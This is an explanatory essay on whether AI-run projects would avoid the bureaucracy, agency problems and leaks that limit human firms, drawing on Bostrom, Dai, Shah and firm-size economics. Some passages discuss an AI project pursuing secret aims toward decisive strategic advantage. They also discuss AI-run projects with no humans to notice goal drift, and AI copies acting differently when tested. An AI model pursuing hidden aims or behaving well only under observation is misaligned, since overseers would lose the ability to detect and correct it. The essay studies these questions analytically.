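# Would bureaucracy, agency problems and leaks limit an AI project as they limit human firms?

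## What is claimed about AI projects and human organisations?

Large organisations can do things that small ones cannot, but their size offsets part of that advantage. Managers add layers of approval, employees pursue aims that differ from their employer's, and people who leave take secrets with them. An AI project, meaning an organised effort to build and improve advanced AI with its staff, computers and secrets, might have the same problems or avoid them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in one paragraph of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that far exceed human intelligence, that an AI system could avoid some of these problems, and so could grow faster and give away less to its rivals.

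The argument uses several terms from economics. Economies of scale occur when the cost of each unit falls as an organisation grows. A baker pays about as much to heat a full oven as to heat one holding a single loaf, so each loaf costs less when the oven is full. Diseconomies of scale occur when unit cost rises with growth, as when a restaurant owner opens a tenth branch and has to hire people to supervise the branch managers. A coordination cost is the time, effort and error that people spend fitting their work together, even when they all want the same thing. Six friends who all want to have dinner can still need thirty messages to find a date. An agency problem arises when someone who acts for another (the agent) has different goals from the person who gave the task (the principal), and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. A car owner who knows nothing about brakes has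 this problem with a mechanic who earns more by replacing them. A trade secret is knowledge, such as a soft drink recipe, that is commercially valuable because rivals lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect.

### Bostrom's argument

The paragraph comes from a chapter on whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. In Bostrom's account, the answer depends largely on diffusion, the spread of an innovation from the organisation that made it to its rivals. If followers can easily copy the leader's ideas, the gap stays narrow. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind against the cyclist in front. He adds that a follower who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead and may no longer be able to absorb what the leader invents.

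He then considers a leader that is itself an AI system. In human-run organisations, he writes, bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems, including the difficulty of keeping trade secrets, counteract economies of scale. Unlike human workers, the parts of an AI system need not have preferences that conflict with those of the whole. Without them, much of the loss from agency problems would disappear. The system could also pursue secret aims over a long time more easily, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

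Bostrom hedges nearly every step of this argument. An AI "might" avoid "some" of the diseconomies, and its modules "need not" diverge. The saving is "a sizeable chunk" of the inefficiency that agency problems cause, and he makes no estimate for other kinds of inefficiency. He lists bureaucracy among the troubles of human organisations, but loyal modules would solve only agency problems. A large body of perfectly loyal workers would still have to find out what the others were doing. Bostrom comes close to granting this in an endnote to the previous chapter, where he says that running more copies of an AI program should raise output on work that divides easily, but that the full return requires some coordination among the copies.

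He also qualifies the point about secrets, again in an endnote. A seed AI, his term for an early system that can improve itself, could be especially easy to steal because it is software that a thief could send over a network or carry on a memory device. Loyal parts protect a project against bribed insiders but do not, by themselves, protect it against outside thieves.

Bostrom says the problems that limit human organisations would presumably also limit an AI project for as long as humans operate it. In a human-run project, people set the goals, check the work and take the main decisions, however much of the labour AI does. Bostrom claims an advantage only for AI-run projects, in which AI systems do the managing as well as the work.

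His model of AI progress helps to locate the difference. He writes the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{\mathcal{R}}, \qquad O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ the skilled effort that goes into improving it and $\mathcal{R}$ the difficulty of improving it. The effort comes from the system itself, from the project's staff and from the outside world. Early on, the staff and the outside world supply most of it, so an organisation that wastes its researchers' time slows its own progress directly. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more than the other two together, and one might think that waste among the staff then hardly matters. But the crossover concerns who does the work of improvement, and people could go on approving every step long after AI had taken over nearly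 all of that work. Their meetings would then hold up a much larger workforce.

For Bostrom, the question matters because it affects how long a lead one project has over the next. He looks at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century (fission bombs, fusion bombs, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several warheads) and puts the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at between one and sixty months. In many cases, espionage and published information helped the follower. Gaps of this size can decide a race in which progress accelerates. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months ahead, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Faster growth inside the leading project,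 or fewer leaks from it, would lengthen the lead.

A separate question is how much Bostrom's case depends on loyalty. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, lists AI solutions to loyalty problems among several things that could widen the gap, along with the speed of the takeoff (the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI). In a guest contribution to the same post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that small groups with a new technology usually lose their lead. They still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and they usually sell or lease the technology because it is worth more when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

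Reducing agency problems could hardly produce a factor of that size. It would probably matter most in a slow race, where small differences in growth and leakage have years to add up. In a takeoff that lasted days, rivals would have no time to copy anything, even if the leader kept its secrets badly.

### Wei Dai's stronger version

Five years later Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, reached a bolder conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He apparently did not have Bostrom's paragraph in mind, since a reader pointed out the overlap only later. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) starts from the observation that many industries offer large gains from size. A company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and a network becomes more useful with each new user.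 Two monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because each can then supply the other at cost instead of at a marked-up price that prevented some worthwhile trades. Companies nonetheless stop growing at a certain size. Dai's explanation is that coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, which is one of several explanations economists have considered.

He then imagines a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. He argues that such a company would avoid almost all internal coordination costs. Nobody would need to audit the workers or reward them for honesty. Workers would not spend effort on looking valuable, and departments would not hide information to get a better deal from each other. The AGIs could be separate copies with no explicit formula for their goals, as long as they all served the same person.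 If the copies also manage the company, the project is AI-run even with a human at the top.

Dai uses "coordination costs" more broadly than the definition above, to include agency problems, and specifies that he means the costs that differing values cause. His "almost all" therefore assumes that differing values cause nearly all of the trouble large organisations have in fitting their work together, a premise Bostrom never adopted. If poor communication causes half of that trouble, Dai's company still improves on a human one and can grow larger, but its size is still limited.

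Dai extends his argument from companies to states. On grounds of efficiency alone, he sees no reason why copies of a single AGI should not control an entire economy. He suggests that some governments might come to the same view, nationalise all productive assets and place them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or to a small, close-knit group. He expects that countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage. In the discussion that followed, he said that many intellectuals had once expected, from theory, that Soviet central planning would outperform markets. He called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

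### What loyalty leaves unsolved

In comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument quite compelling, assuming people can build human-level AGI that does what a given person intends. But he added that removing agency problems would not remove problems of "information asymmetry".

Dai at first took the phrase in the economist's sense. A monopolist would like to know the most that each buyer would pay, but buyers will not say, because an honest answer would raise their price. Dai replied that copies of one AGI share the same values, so they can ask one another and expect the truth. Shah, however, had meant that different parts of an AI system hold different information, that passing it around takes effort, and that the parts may also differ in what they are good at. When he worked in large companies, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan,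 so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. He suggested that leaving staff without a full understanding of the plan might even be the most efficient way to work with perfectly loyal people, since explaining it all to everyone could take more effort than it saved.

Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Loyal managers could split a company into divisions that each run like a separate firm, and the chief executive would step in only in the rare cases where joint action is worthwhile. The company would then need little more internal communication than separate firms do, and it could still get some gains from its size, for instance by having its divisions trade at efficient prices. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer face outside competitors, so the company couldn't learn from watching firms succeed or fail at the same task,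 though he guessed that this loss was small. Dai pointed out that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. Shah agreed, but he had pictured each division as a monopoly in its field, which would leave the company with no alternative to that division.

By the end, Shah was more convinced that agency problems are significantly larger than the other costs, while Dai still had some doubt. Shah's concession was only about relative size and does not undermine his original point. Neither had measurements. They relied on theory, Shah's memories of office life, and accounts of corporate dysfunction such as *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers that Shah was unsure how far to believe.

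Shah also noted that an AI's loyalty depends on how people build it. If a company used many specialised AI services, each optimised for its own task, agency problems would probably reappear between them. Dai agreed, and for this reason expected competition to favour a single general system.

Dai's remaining doubt came from Hanson, who had written that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson was answering a paper by Carl Shulman about emulations, which are working computer copies of human brains. Shulman had argued that groups of emulations could share one set of values so fully that members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson replied that when parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may drift apart too, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources. Restarting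 every worker from one saved copy would prevent drift, but the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also thought property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman hoped to get from shared values. He expected somewhat larger organisations at most, not ones on the scale of a civilisation.

Dai thought AGI would escape this trade-off, since each copy could specialise and "probably" still keep the values of the whole. The disagreement depends on whether copies that start out alike still have the same values after learning different jobs, which neither man could check.

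### Three costs and two kinds of project

Bostrom discusses bureaucracy, agency problems and trade secrets together, but they involve three problems that can vary independently. The first is that workers have different goals. Bostrom and Dai both assume this away for AI workers: Bostrom says that the parts need not diverge, and Dai stipulates that every worker serves the chief executive. The second problem, which Shah emphasises, is handling information. Even workers who agree completely have to gather knowledge, pass it on and act on it before it goes out of date. A thousand copies of one model might therefore share every goal and still duplicate each other's work. Conversely, they might coordinate very well on something nobody asked for. The third problem is leaks. Loyalty helps against leaks by insiders, but not against theft or rivals who study what the project has released.

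Each of these problems also depends on who runs the project. In a human-run project, AI labour may remove much of the problem at lower levels, but the people at the top would still have rivalries and limited time to read reports, and any of them could leave for a competitor. An AI-run project would have none of these difficulties, but it would also have no people who could notice during their ordinary work that the AI systems' goals had begun to differ from their own.

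## Why do human firms stop growing, and how strong is the evidence?

Bostrom and Dai both believe that something limits the growth of human organisations. Economists have been trying to explain this limit since 1937, and they disagree about how much of it loyal workers would remove.

### Coase's question

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why people set up firms, in which managers direct production, if prices can direct it instead. Economists of Coase's day described an economy coordinated by prices. If one trade runs short of workers, wages there rise and people move into it without being ordered to. Inside a firm, though, a worker moves between departments because a manager tells him to.

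Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions, within limits, for pay. This is especially useful when the employer can't yet say what work the firm will need. A newspaper with a staff photographer, for example, doesn't have to negotiate over each picture.

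Coase offered three possible reasons why one big firm doesn't produce everything, even though firms save these costs. The cost of organising each additional transaction may rise as the firm grows. The person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use people and machines as it grows. And a large firm may have to pay more for the same talent, because some people would rather run a small business than head a department in a big one. Coase mentioned a belief that some small shopkeepers earned less than their own assistants.

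On Coase's account, a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. This point depends on what the alternatives cost, so there is no fixed maximum number of employees. A well-run firm may stop at fifty people because a rival does the next job more cheaply. Coase expected organising costs to rise when a firm's activities were far apart or dissimilar. He also expected the telephone, the telegraph and better management methods to let firms grow larger.

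He did not measure any of these costs, and he said little about why they should rise with size. Later economists proposed several mechanisms.

### Loss through layers

The economist Oliver Williamson took his mechanism from Frederic Bartlett's psychology experiments, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it had become a recognisable cat. The participants often believed they had kept everything important.

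Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that a large firm works like one of these chains. Reports go up through the layers of management and instructions come down, and both change on the way. Also, as the firm grows, a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by knowing less about the old ones.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out Williamson's model before extending it. Each manager directs $s$ people, and each of those people carries out a fraction $\alpha$ of what the manager intended. If the firm has $n$ levels, counting the top one, its output is

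$$Q = h(\alpha s)^{\,n-1}$$

where $h$ is a constant that converts work into units of output. Set $h$ to 1, let every manager direct ten people, and let $\alpha$ be 0.9. A firm with 1,000 workers at the bottom has four levels, and its output is $9^3$, or 729, so the thousand workers do what 729 would do if nothing were lost. A firm with 100,000 workers has six levels, and its output is $9^5$, or 59,049. It has lost about 41% of its workers' effort, against 27% in the smaller firm.

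The loss between layers grows steadily with a firm's size and is a bigger problem than managers' salaries. With ten people under each manager, the smaller firm needs 111 managers and the larger one 11,111, which is about 11 per hundred workers in both. The larger firm pays somewhat more per worker for management only because its most senior people earn more.

It grows slowly, however. Since the number of workers $N$ equals $s^{\,n-1}$, the output formula can also take the form

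$$Q = hN^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln s}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ determines how output scales with the workforce. If it were 1, output would grow in proportion to the number of workers. With $\alpha$ at 0.9 and $s$ at 10, it is about 0.954, so each new layer gives the firm ten times the workers and nine times the output. Total output still rises, but output per worker falls by a tenth.

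Williamson got a limit to size by adding wages. At some point another layer brings in less than it costs. Let $w$ be the wage of a front-line worker, $p$ the price of a unit of output after paying for materials, and $\beta$ the ratio between the pay of one level and the pay of the level below. Profit is highest when

$$n^* - 1 = \frac{1}{\ln \alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{w}{p}\cdot\frac{s}{s-\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln(\alpha s)}\right)$$

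To illustrate this limit with invented numbers, suppose that a worker's output would be worth twice the wage if nothing were lost, and that each level earns 50% more than the one below. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the most profitable firm has about 39,000 front-line workers. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, it has about 8 billion, roughly the world's population. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.9 but a worker's output is worth only 1.5 times the wage, the most profitable firm has about 70 front-line workers.

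Williamson's model does limit a firm's size, but the limit depends heavily on numbers that are hard to measure. Halving the loss at each layer roughly doubles the number of layers a firm can add before it stops growing. Because each layer multiplies the workforce by ten, that roughly squares the number of workers. The calculation also holds the price fixed, whereas a real firm would run out of customers long before its workforce reached the size of the world's population.

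### How much of the loss is disloyalty?

Williamson's $\alpha$ combines two problems central to the dispute between Dai and Shah. A subordinate may fail to carry out a manager's intention because the message was unclear, or because the subordinate wanted something else. Williamson wrote that control loss would exist even if everyone had the same objectives and would be worse if they did not, but he gave no figure for how much each problem contributes.

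We can separate them by writing $\alpha = \alpha_I\,\alpha_G$, where $\alpha_I$ is the fraction that survives garbled information and $\alpha_G$ the fraction that survives differing goals. If both are about 0.95, their product is about 0.9. Making every worker perfectly loyal would then raise $\alpha$ to 0.95, and the firm of 100,000 would do the work of about 77,000 people instead of 59,000, which recovers a little under half of the loss. Perfect loyalty would recover none of the loss if garbled messages caused all of it.

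AI could change either fraction without changing the other. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) points out that people cannot put much of their knowledge into words, so they pass on only a summary when they hand over work, whereas copies of one AI model might pass on their complete working state. That would raise $\alpha_I$, but not necessarily $\alpha_G$. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the goal that a developer sets for an AI system to a contract that cannot cover every case, and concludes that nobody can be sure what the system is really optimising.

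Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to show that bad information could ruin an organisation without any disloyalty. They simulated a boss and an honest, obedient subordinate. The boss needs information both to give good orders and to ask good questions, so a small misunderstanding leads to a slightly worse question, which brings back a slightly worse answer. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. In the other two, control stayed high for the whole run but collapsed when they let the simulation continue. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

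That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that answers deteriorate faster than the questions that prompt them. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control went up and down but did not collapse. The collapses appeared when the researchers raised the quality of the questions to the power 1.2. They based this on Bartlett's finding that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, which supports using a power above 1 but not 1.2 in particular. They also acknowledge that a theoretical model of this kind proves nothing.

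Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors need not accumulate, because effective monitoring could keep them in check and let a firm grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their reply seems inadequate, because an auditor who visits a factory can compare the report with the factory itself. Firms routinely make such checks through stock counts, customer surveys and directors who telephone branch managers directly. Checks cost money, so the loss would become an expense, but that expense need not double every time the firm doubles in size.

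Another objection comes from Calvo and Wellisz (1978), who showed that the number of layers does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when a supervisor is checking on them. If employees can tell, layers may limit size, presumably because employees can then work hard only while someone is looking. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that the result needs bold extra assumptions and that a later paper refuted it mathematically. Even if the result holds, surprise inspections only make people work harder, and do not help a conscientious employee who has misunderstood the instructions.

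### Shirking in teams

A manager's intentions get lost in Williamson's layers, but a team with no layers can also waste effort. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) considered work in which nobody can separate one person's contribution from another's. A standard example is two people lifting heavy crates into a lorry together. Counting the crates does not show how much each person lifted, so each is tempted to let the other do more of the work.

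The temptation to shirk grows with the size of the team. In an equal partnership of $n$ people, each partner bears the whole burden of an extra hour's work but receives only $1/n$ of what it produces. Suppose that an effort of $e$ adds $e$ to the team's output and imposes a burden equivalent to $e^2/2$ units of output on the person who makes it. The partnership as a whole does best if everyone chooses $e = 1$, but a partner who considers only her own gain chooses $e = 1/n$. Ten such partners produce 1 unit in total instead of 10. After subtracting the burden of effort, their net gain is 19% of the maximum possible, compared with about 2% for a hundred partners.

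One might hope to fix this with a cleverer way of dividing the money. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no such division exists, as long as the team can observe only its total output and shares all of it among its members. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, gives the proof in detail. Let $x$ be total output, $a_i$ the effort of member $i$, $v_i(a_i)$ what that effort costs the member, and $s_i(x)$ the member's pay. The best effort for the team satisfies the first equation below, and the effort that a self-interested member chooses satisfies the second:

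$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i), \qquad s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

Both can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$ for every member, meaning that each receives the whole of every extra pound the team earns. But if the members together receive exactly what the team earns, these derivatives must add up to 1, so they can't all equal 1 in a team of two or more.

As Border notes, this short argument covers only pay schemes in which pay changes smoothly with output, and a team might use bonuses or fines that start at some threshold. His full proof covers those too, and it is more intuitive. Suppose output falls slightly below target. Any member could have caused the shortfall by slacking, and nobody can tell who did. To deter everyone, the scheme has to cut each person's pay by at least what that person would have gained from slacking, so the cuts have to add up to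 about $n$ times the gain of a single slacker. But output has fallen by only about one such gain, and the team's rules require it to pay out all the money it takes in, so total pay can't fall by enough.

The proof also suggests a solution, which is for the team to stop sharing out everything it produces. In the example with ten partners, an outside owner could promise each of them 0.9 if total output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. A partner who works fully keeps 0.4 after the cost of her effort, while one who slacks while the others work gets nothing. All ten can therefore choose to work, and the owner keeps 1 unit. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever is left after paying wages, and so has a reason to watch carefully. Holmstrom's solution doesn't require anyone to watch the workers. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the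 firm* points out that shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because they can take the profit instead of the team.

The all-or-nothing bonus can fail if the partners expect each other to slack, because no one can reach the target alone and so no one has a reason to work. According to notes on Holmstrom's *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999), a team that punishes itself by destroying output also has to make the threat credible, because after a bad year everyone would rather renegotiate. In a firm of 100,000 people, the weather or a competitor's new product moves the annual result far more than any one employee does, so a bonus tied to that result reflects little of each person's own work.

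Firms therefore combine owners with supervisors. The supervisors need watching too, so a large firm ends up with the layers of supervision that Williamson described. We can infer little about how large a firm can become from Holmstrom's theorem alone, because it applies to two people as much as to two thousand. It does explain why big businesses have owners and rarely divide all their earnings equally among their workers.

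### Links between people

Even people who work hard for the same goal have to talk to each other. Imas and colleagues give the example of a software product. Two people sitting side by side can keep the whole design in their heads and sort out a mismatch at once, whereas twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings and lose information at each handover. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, put a number on this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a group of $n$ people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of links is

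$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so five people have 10 links, 50 have 1,225 and 1,000 have 499,500. Brooks used this formula to help explain why adding people to a late software project tends to make it later.

Unlike Williamson's losses, the time colleagues spend talking to each other can set a hard limit. Suppose each pair has to talk for ten minutes in a 40-hour week. In a group of 50, each person spends about eight hours talking. In a group of 241, each person spends all 40, and nobody does any work. Total output peaks at about 120 people, because each person added after that takes more working time from the others than they contribute.

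Few large organisations work like this, because most of their members do not need to talk to each other. In a hierarchy where everyone except the chief executive reports to one person, 1,000 people need only 999 links. Brooks himself thought the purpose of organisation was to reduce the communication a project needs.

Luis Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, worked out what such a hierarchy should look like if its purpose is to save expert attention. In his model, workers run into common and rare problems as they produce. Learning to solve a problem and answering someone else's question both take effort. The most efficient arrangement is for front-line workers to learn the common problems and pass the others up to specialists, who pass the rarest ones up again. Each layer is smaller than the one below it.

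To see how much attention this can save, suppose a worker meets 100 problems a week and solves 95 of them alone, and a manager needs fifteen minutes for each of the other five. One manager with a 40-hour week can then support 32 workers. If the workers learn to solve 98, the same manager can support 80. Garicano also found that when asking becomes easier, workers learn less and refer more problems upwards, whereas when learning becomes easier, they solve more themselves. Either change allows each manager to support more people.

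With so few links, messages have to travel further. In a firm with six levels, a message between two front-line workers in different divisions may have to go up five steps and down five. If each step garbles some of it, the firm saves time on meetings but suffers the kind of loss Williamson described. Giving each manager fewer people improves communication at each step but adds steps. With 100,000 workers, a firm with ten people under each manager and $\alpha$ at 0.9 carries out 59% of what its leaders intend. A firm with five under each manager needs about seven steps instead of five, so its $\alpha$ would have to be at least 0.93 to do as well. It would also need about 25 managers per hundred workers instead of 11.

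Managers can also avoid sending messages up and down the hierarchy by dividing the firm into parts that rarely need each other. A restaurant chain can open a new branch without consulting staff at the others. A team designing an aircraft engine can't divide its work this way, because a change in one component affects many others. How fast coordination costs grow therefore depends on how closely the parts of the work are connected, as well as on how many people do it.

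### Measurements inside firms

These mechanisms are plausible, but that does not show how large their effects are. Frank Knight, a contemporary of Coase, complained that economists often mentioned diminishing returns to management but rarely studied them. In *Limits of Firm Size*, a literature survey from about 2002, Canbäck quotes Knight and reports finding no systematic study of the subject as a whole.

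The direct evidence most relevant to AI projects concerns research. In *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D* (1994), Todd Zenger surveyed current and former engineers at two large high-technology companies, including some who had left for much smaller firms. Small firms tied pay more closely to performance, attracted more able engineers and got more effort from them. This supports Coase's suggestion that large firms find some kinds of talent harder to obtain. It also fits Holmstrom's theory, because one engineer's work is easier to see and reward in a small group.

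The study is limited because engineers who leave a large company for a start-up differ from those who stay, and people don't judge their own effort impartially. It also isolates incentives, so it provides little evidence about how much time the engineers lost in meetings or how often they misunderstood each other. If Zenger is right, much of the handicap of big research organisations comes from the difficulty of choosing and motivating people, which Bostrom expected an AI system to avoid.

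Staffan Canbäck's doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), tested a later and broader version of Williamson's theory on 784 large American manufacturers. This version lists four ways in which size harms a firm: employees feel less committed when their jobs become narrow, top managers become insulated from criticism, individual performance becomes hard to reward, and information becomes distorted between layers. Canbäck used a statistical method that estimates several linked relationships at once, so he could look for the harm from bureaucracy separately from the benefits of scale.

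He found that bureaucratic problems increased with size and were associated with slower growth and lower profitability, while economies of scale had the opposite effect. Firms reduced the harm by organising into largely independent divisions. Because the effects tended to cancel out, large firms as a group did not perform clearly better or worse than smaller ones. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) later presented this work to economists.

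The sample contained only large firms that had survived, and Canbäck compared different firms rather than tracking each one as it grew. Good management could make a firm both larger and less bureaucratic, so the comparison cannot show how doubling in size would affect a given firm. The thesis is reasonable evidence that large manufacturers have bureaucratic costs, but much weaker evidence of how large those costs are.

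Broader surveys of industry also found no sharp penalty for size. Pollock's *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* quotes a summary of a 1990 textbook by F. M. Scherer and David Ross, who found that firms of very different sizes in the same industry were about equally efficient. They also thought many American manufacturers were larger than economies of scale required. That would be hard to explain if growing past the efficient size were very costly, though one possible reason is market power, since a firm that can raise its prices can afford some waste.

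### The sizes of firms

If the costs of size limit how large firms can grow, the limit should be visible in firm sizes. Canbäck, Samouel and Price describe two simple patterns that firm sizes might follow, but economists observe neither. If nothing held large firms back, industries would become more and more concentrated until a single firm was left. If each industry had one best size, most of its firms would be close to that size, and a growing economy would have more firms instead of bigger ones.

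Robert Axtell (2001), in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, used census data for 1997 that covered about 5.5 million American firms with employees. The average firm had 19 workers, but hardly any size was typical. The share of firms with at least $S$ employees was close to

$$\Pr(\text{size} \ge S) \propto S^{-1.06}$$

over almost the whole range, from the smallest businesses to the largest corporations. Firms with at least 10,000 employees were thus about 9% as common as firms with at least 1,000, and these in turn were about 9% as common as firms with at least 100. If many firms had run into a common ceiling, the largest sizes would have been much rarer than this pattern implies, and Axtell found no clear sign of that.

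Firm sizes can follow a smooth pattern even if growth makes firms work less well. Two years earlier, Axtell had built a computer model in which workers join firms, share the output equally and put in less effort as their firm grows. Eventually the hard workers leave and the firm shrinks or breaks up, while others grow in its place. This model also produced a few very large firms and a great many small ones. The agency problem of workers slacking limited how long each firm prospered, but the overall distribution showed no visible ceiling on firm size.

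Growth rates provide a more direct test, because if diseconomies of scale were strong, growth should slow as firms get larger. The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size, so that a company with 10,000 employees is as likely to grow by 5% as one with 100. In *The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the US Manufacturing Sector* (1987), Bronwyn Hall tested Gibrat's proposal on publicly traded companies. Growth slowed somewhat with size among the smaller companies, but not among the larger ones, where bureaucracy should be worst.

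Small firms also tend to be young, which distorts comparisons of growth by size. In *Who Creates Jobs?*, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda (2013) used records of nearly all private American employers. Small firms appeared to grow faster than large ones, but the difference disappeared when they compared firms of the same age. This suggests that size itself does little to slow a firm's growth. Still, a firm grows only when its managers think growth will be profitable, so growth rates are poor evidence about costs that the firm has managed to offset.

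Some firms have grown past supposed limits on size. In the summary of his thesis, Canbäck pointed out that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of management at the time of his research. He took this as a common-sense reason to believe in limits, though not as proof. Walmart and Amazon have since each employed more than 1.5 million people.

The largest American firms' share of assets and sales has risen over the long term. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics going back to the early twentieth century. The largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor and colleagues, 2020) measures sales within narrow industries. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms'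 share rose from about 38% to 43% in the average manufacturing industry and from about 15% to 30% in retail.

A large market share doesn't prove that a firm is efficient, since the firm may have gained it by buying competitors. Knight also warned that the prospect of monopoly profit gives firms a reason to keep expanding even when growth makes them less efficient. Still, the way many firms grew is informative. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found in *The Industrial Revolution in Services* (2023) that the leading American service and retail firms expanded mainly by opening in more towns. A new shop that resembles a firm's existing shops needs few new decisions. This fits Coase's expectation that organising costs depend on how dissimilar a firm's activities are, and that better communication over distance allows firms to grow.

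### A ceiling or a drag?

The evidence suggests that the disadvantages of size slow the growth of human firms in general, and that any hard limit depends on the kind of work and how it is organised. Some firms have over a million employees, large companies do not stop growing at a common size, and the largest have been getting larger for most of a century. A limit is most plausible where everyone's work depends on everyone else's, as in Brooks's formula. These findings are hard to apply to AI because the best data on very large firms come from retail and manufacturing, while designing a new AI system is probably more like designing an aircraft engine than opening shops.

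It is much more certain that size imposes costs on firms than how large those costs are. Large and small firms perform about equally well on average, either because the benefits and costs of size are both small or because both are large and cancel out. An AI project that avoided the costs would gain little if both are small. If both are large, it would keep large benefits that human firms now lose, and Bostrom's argument would be much more important. Canbäck's results suggest that both are large, but a single comparison of surviving manufacturers isn't enough to establish this.

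Williamson's model gives a rough sense of scale. In a firm of 100,000 workers, eliminating all losses between layers, whether from garbled messages or disloyalty, would multiply output by 1.7 if $\alpha$ is 0.9 and by about 3 if $\alpha$ is 0.8. Either would be a considerable advantage over a rival of the same size, but far short of Christiano's factor of 10,000.

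## Would AI workers pursue their organisation's goals?

In the example of a firm with 100,000 workers, perfect loyalty recovered a little under half of the effort lost between layers, assuming that differing goals and garbled messages did equal damage. No firm can get that much loyalty from people. It hires adults whose characters are already formed, then pays for supervisors, bonuses and audits to limit the damage from differing goals. An AI developer starts from a better position, because training shapes an AI worker's character as well as teaching it what to do.

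### Workers with no dislike of work

Hadfield and Koh argue that most people inherently dislike work and that AI agents need not share this dislike. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule called a reward function rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If the reward function gives nothing for idleness, the system has no reason to shirk, and nobody has to watch it or threaten it with dismissal. Hadfield and Koh say only that designers can "ostensibly" build such rewards.

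Removing the burden of effort would matter most in the kind of team that Holmstrom studied. In a team of ten partners, each slacks because effort is a burden to her and she receives only a tenth of what it produces. Without that burden, even a thousandth would be reason enough to work fully.

Effort still costs the project money, since the owner pays for the computing time. To limit this cost, a developer may reduce an AI agent's reward slightly for each extra step during training, so the agent learns to stop once further effort isn't worth the penalty. If the penalty matches the true cost of computing, the agent learns to stop when the owner would want it to. If the penalty is too high, the agent stops too early, as a lazy employee might. But the developer can correct the penalty and train the agent again, whereas an employer cannot adjust how much people dislike work.

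People also want promotions, bigger departments and better jobs elsewhere. Imas and colleagues count these private career concerns among the reasons human organisations run into decreasing returns. They write that copies of a single AI model share the same weights and "execute a common objective".

### Testing and selecting copies

An employer can learn little from an interview about whether a cashier will steal when left alone with a full till, and may find out only after the money is gone. A developer can test a copy of an AI model with a simulated till, record what it does, delete it and repeat the test with a fresh copy. Hadfield and Koh mention work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) on using gaps in AI systems' memory to screen for alignment. One way this could work is that a copy with no memory of earlier tests can't easily tell another test from real work, so it has a reason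 to behave well in both.

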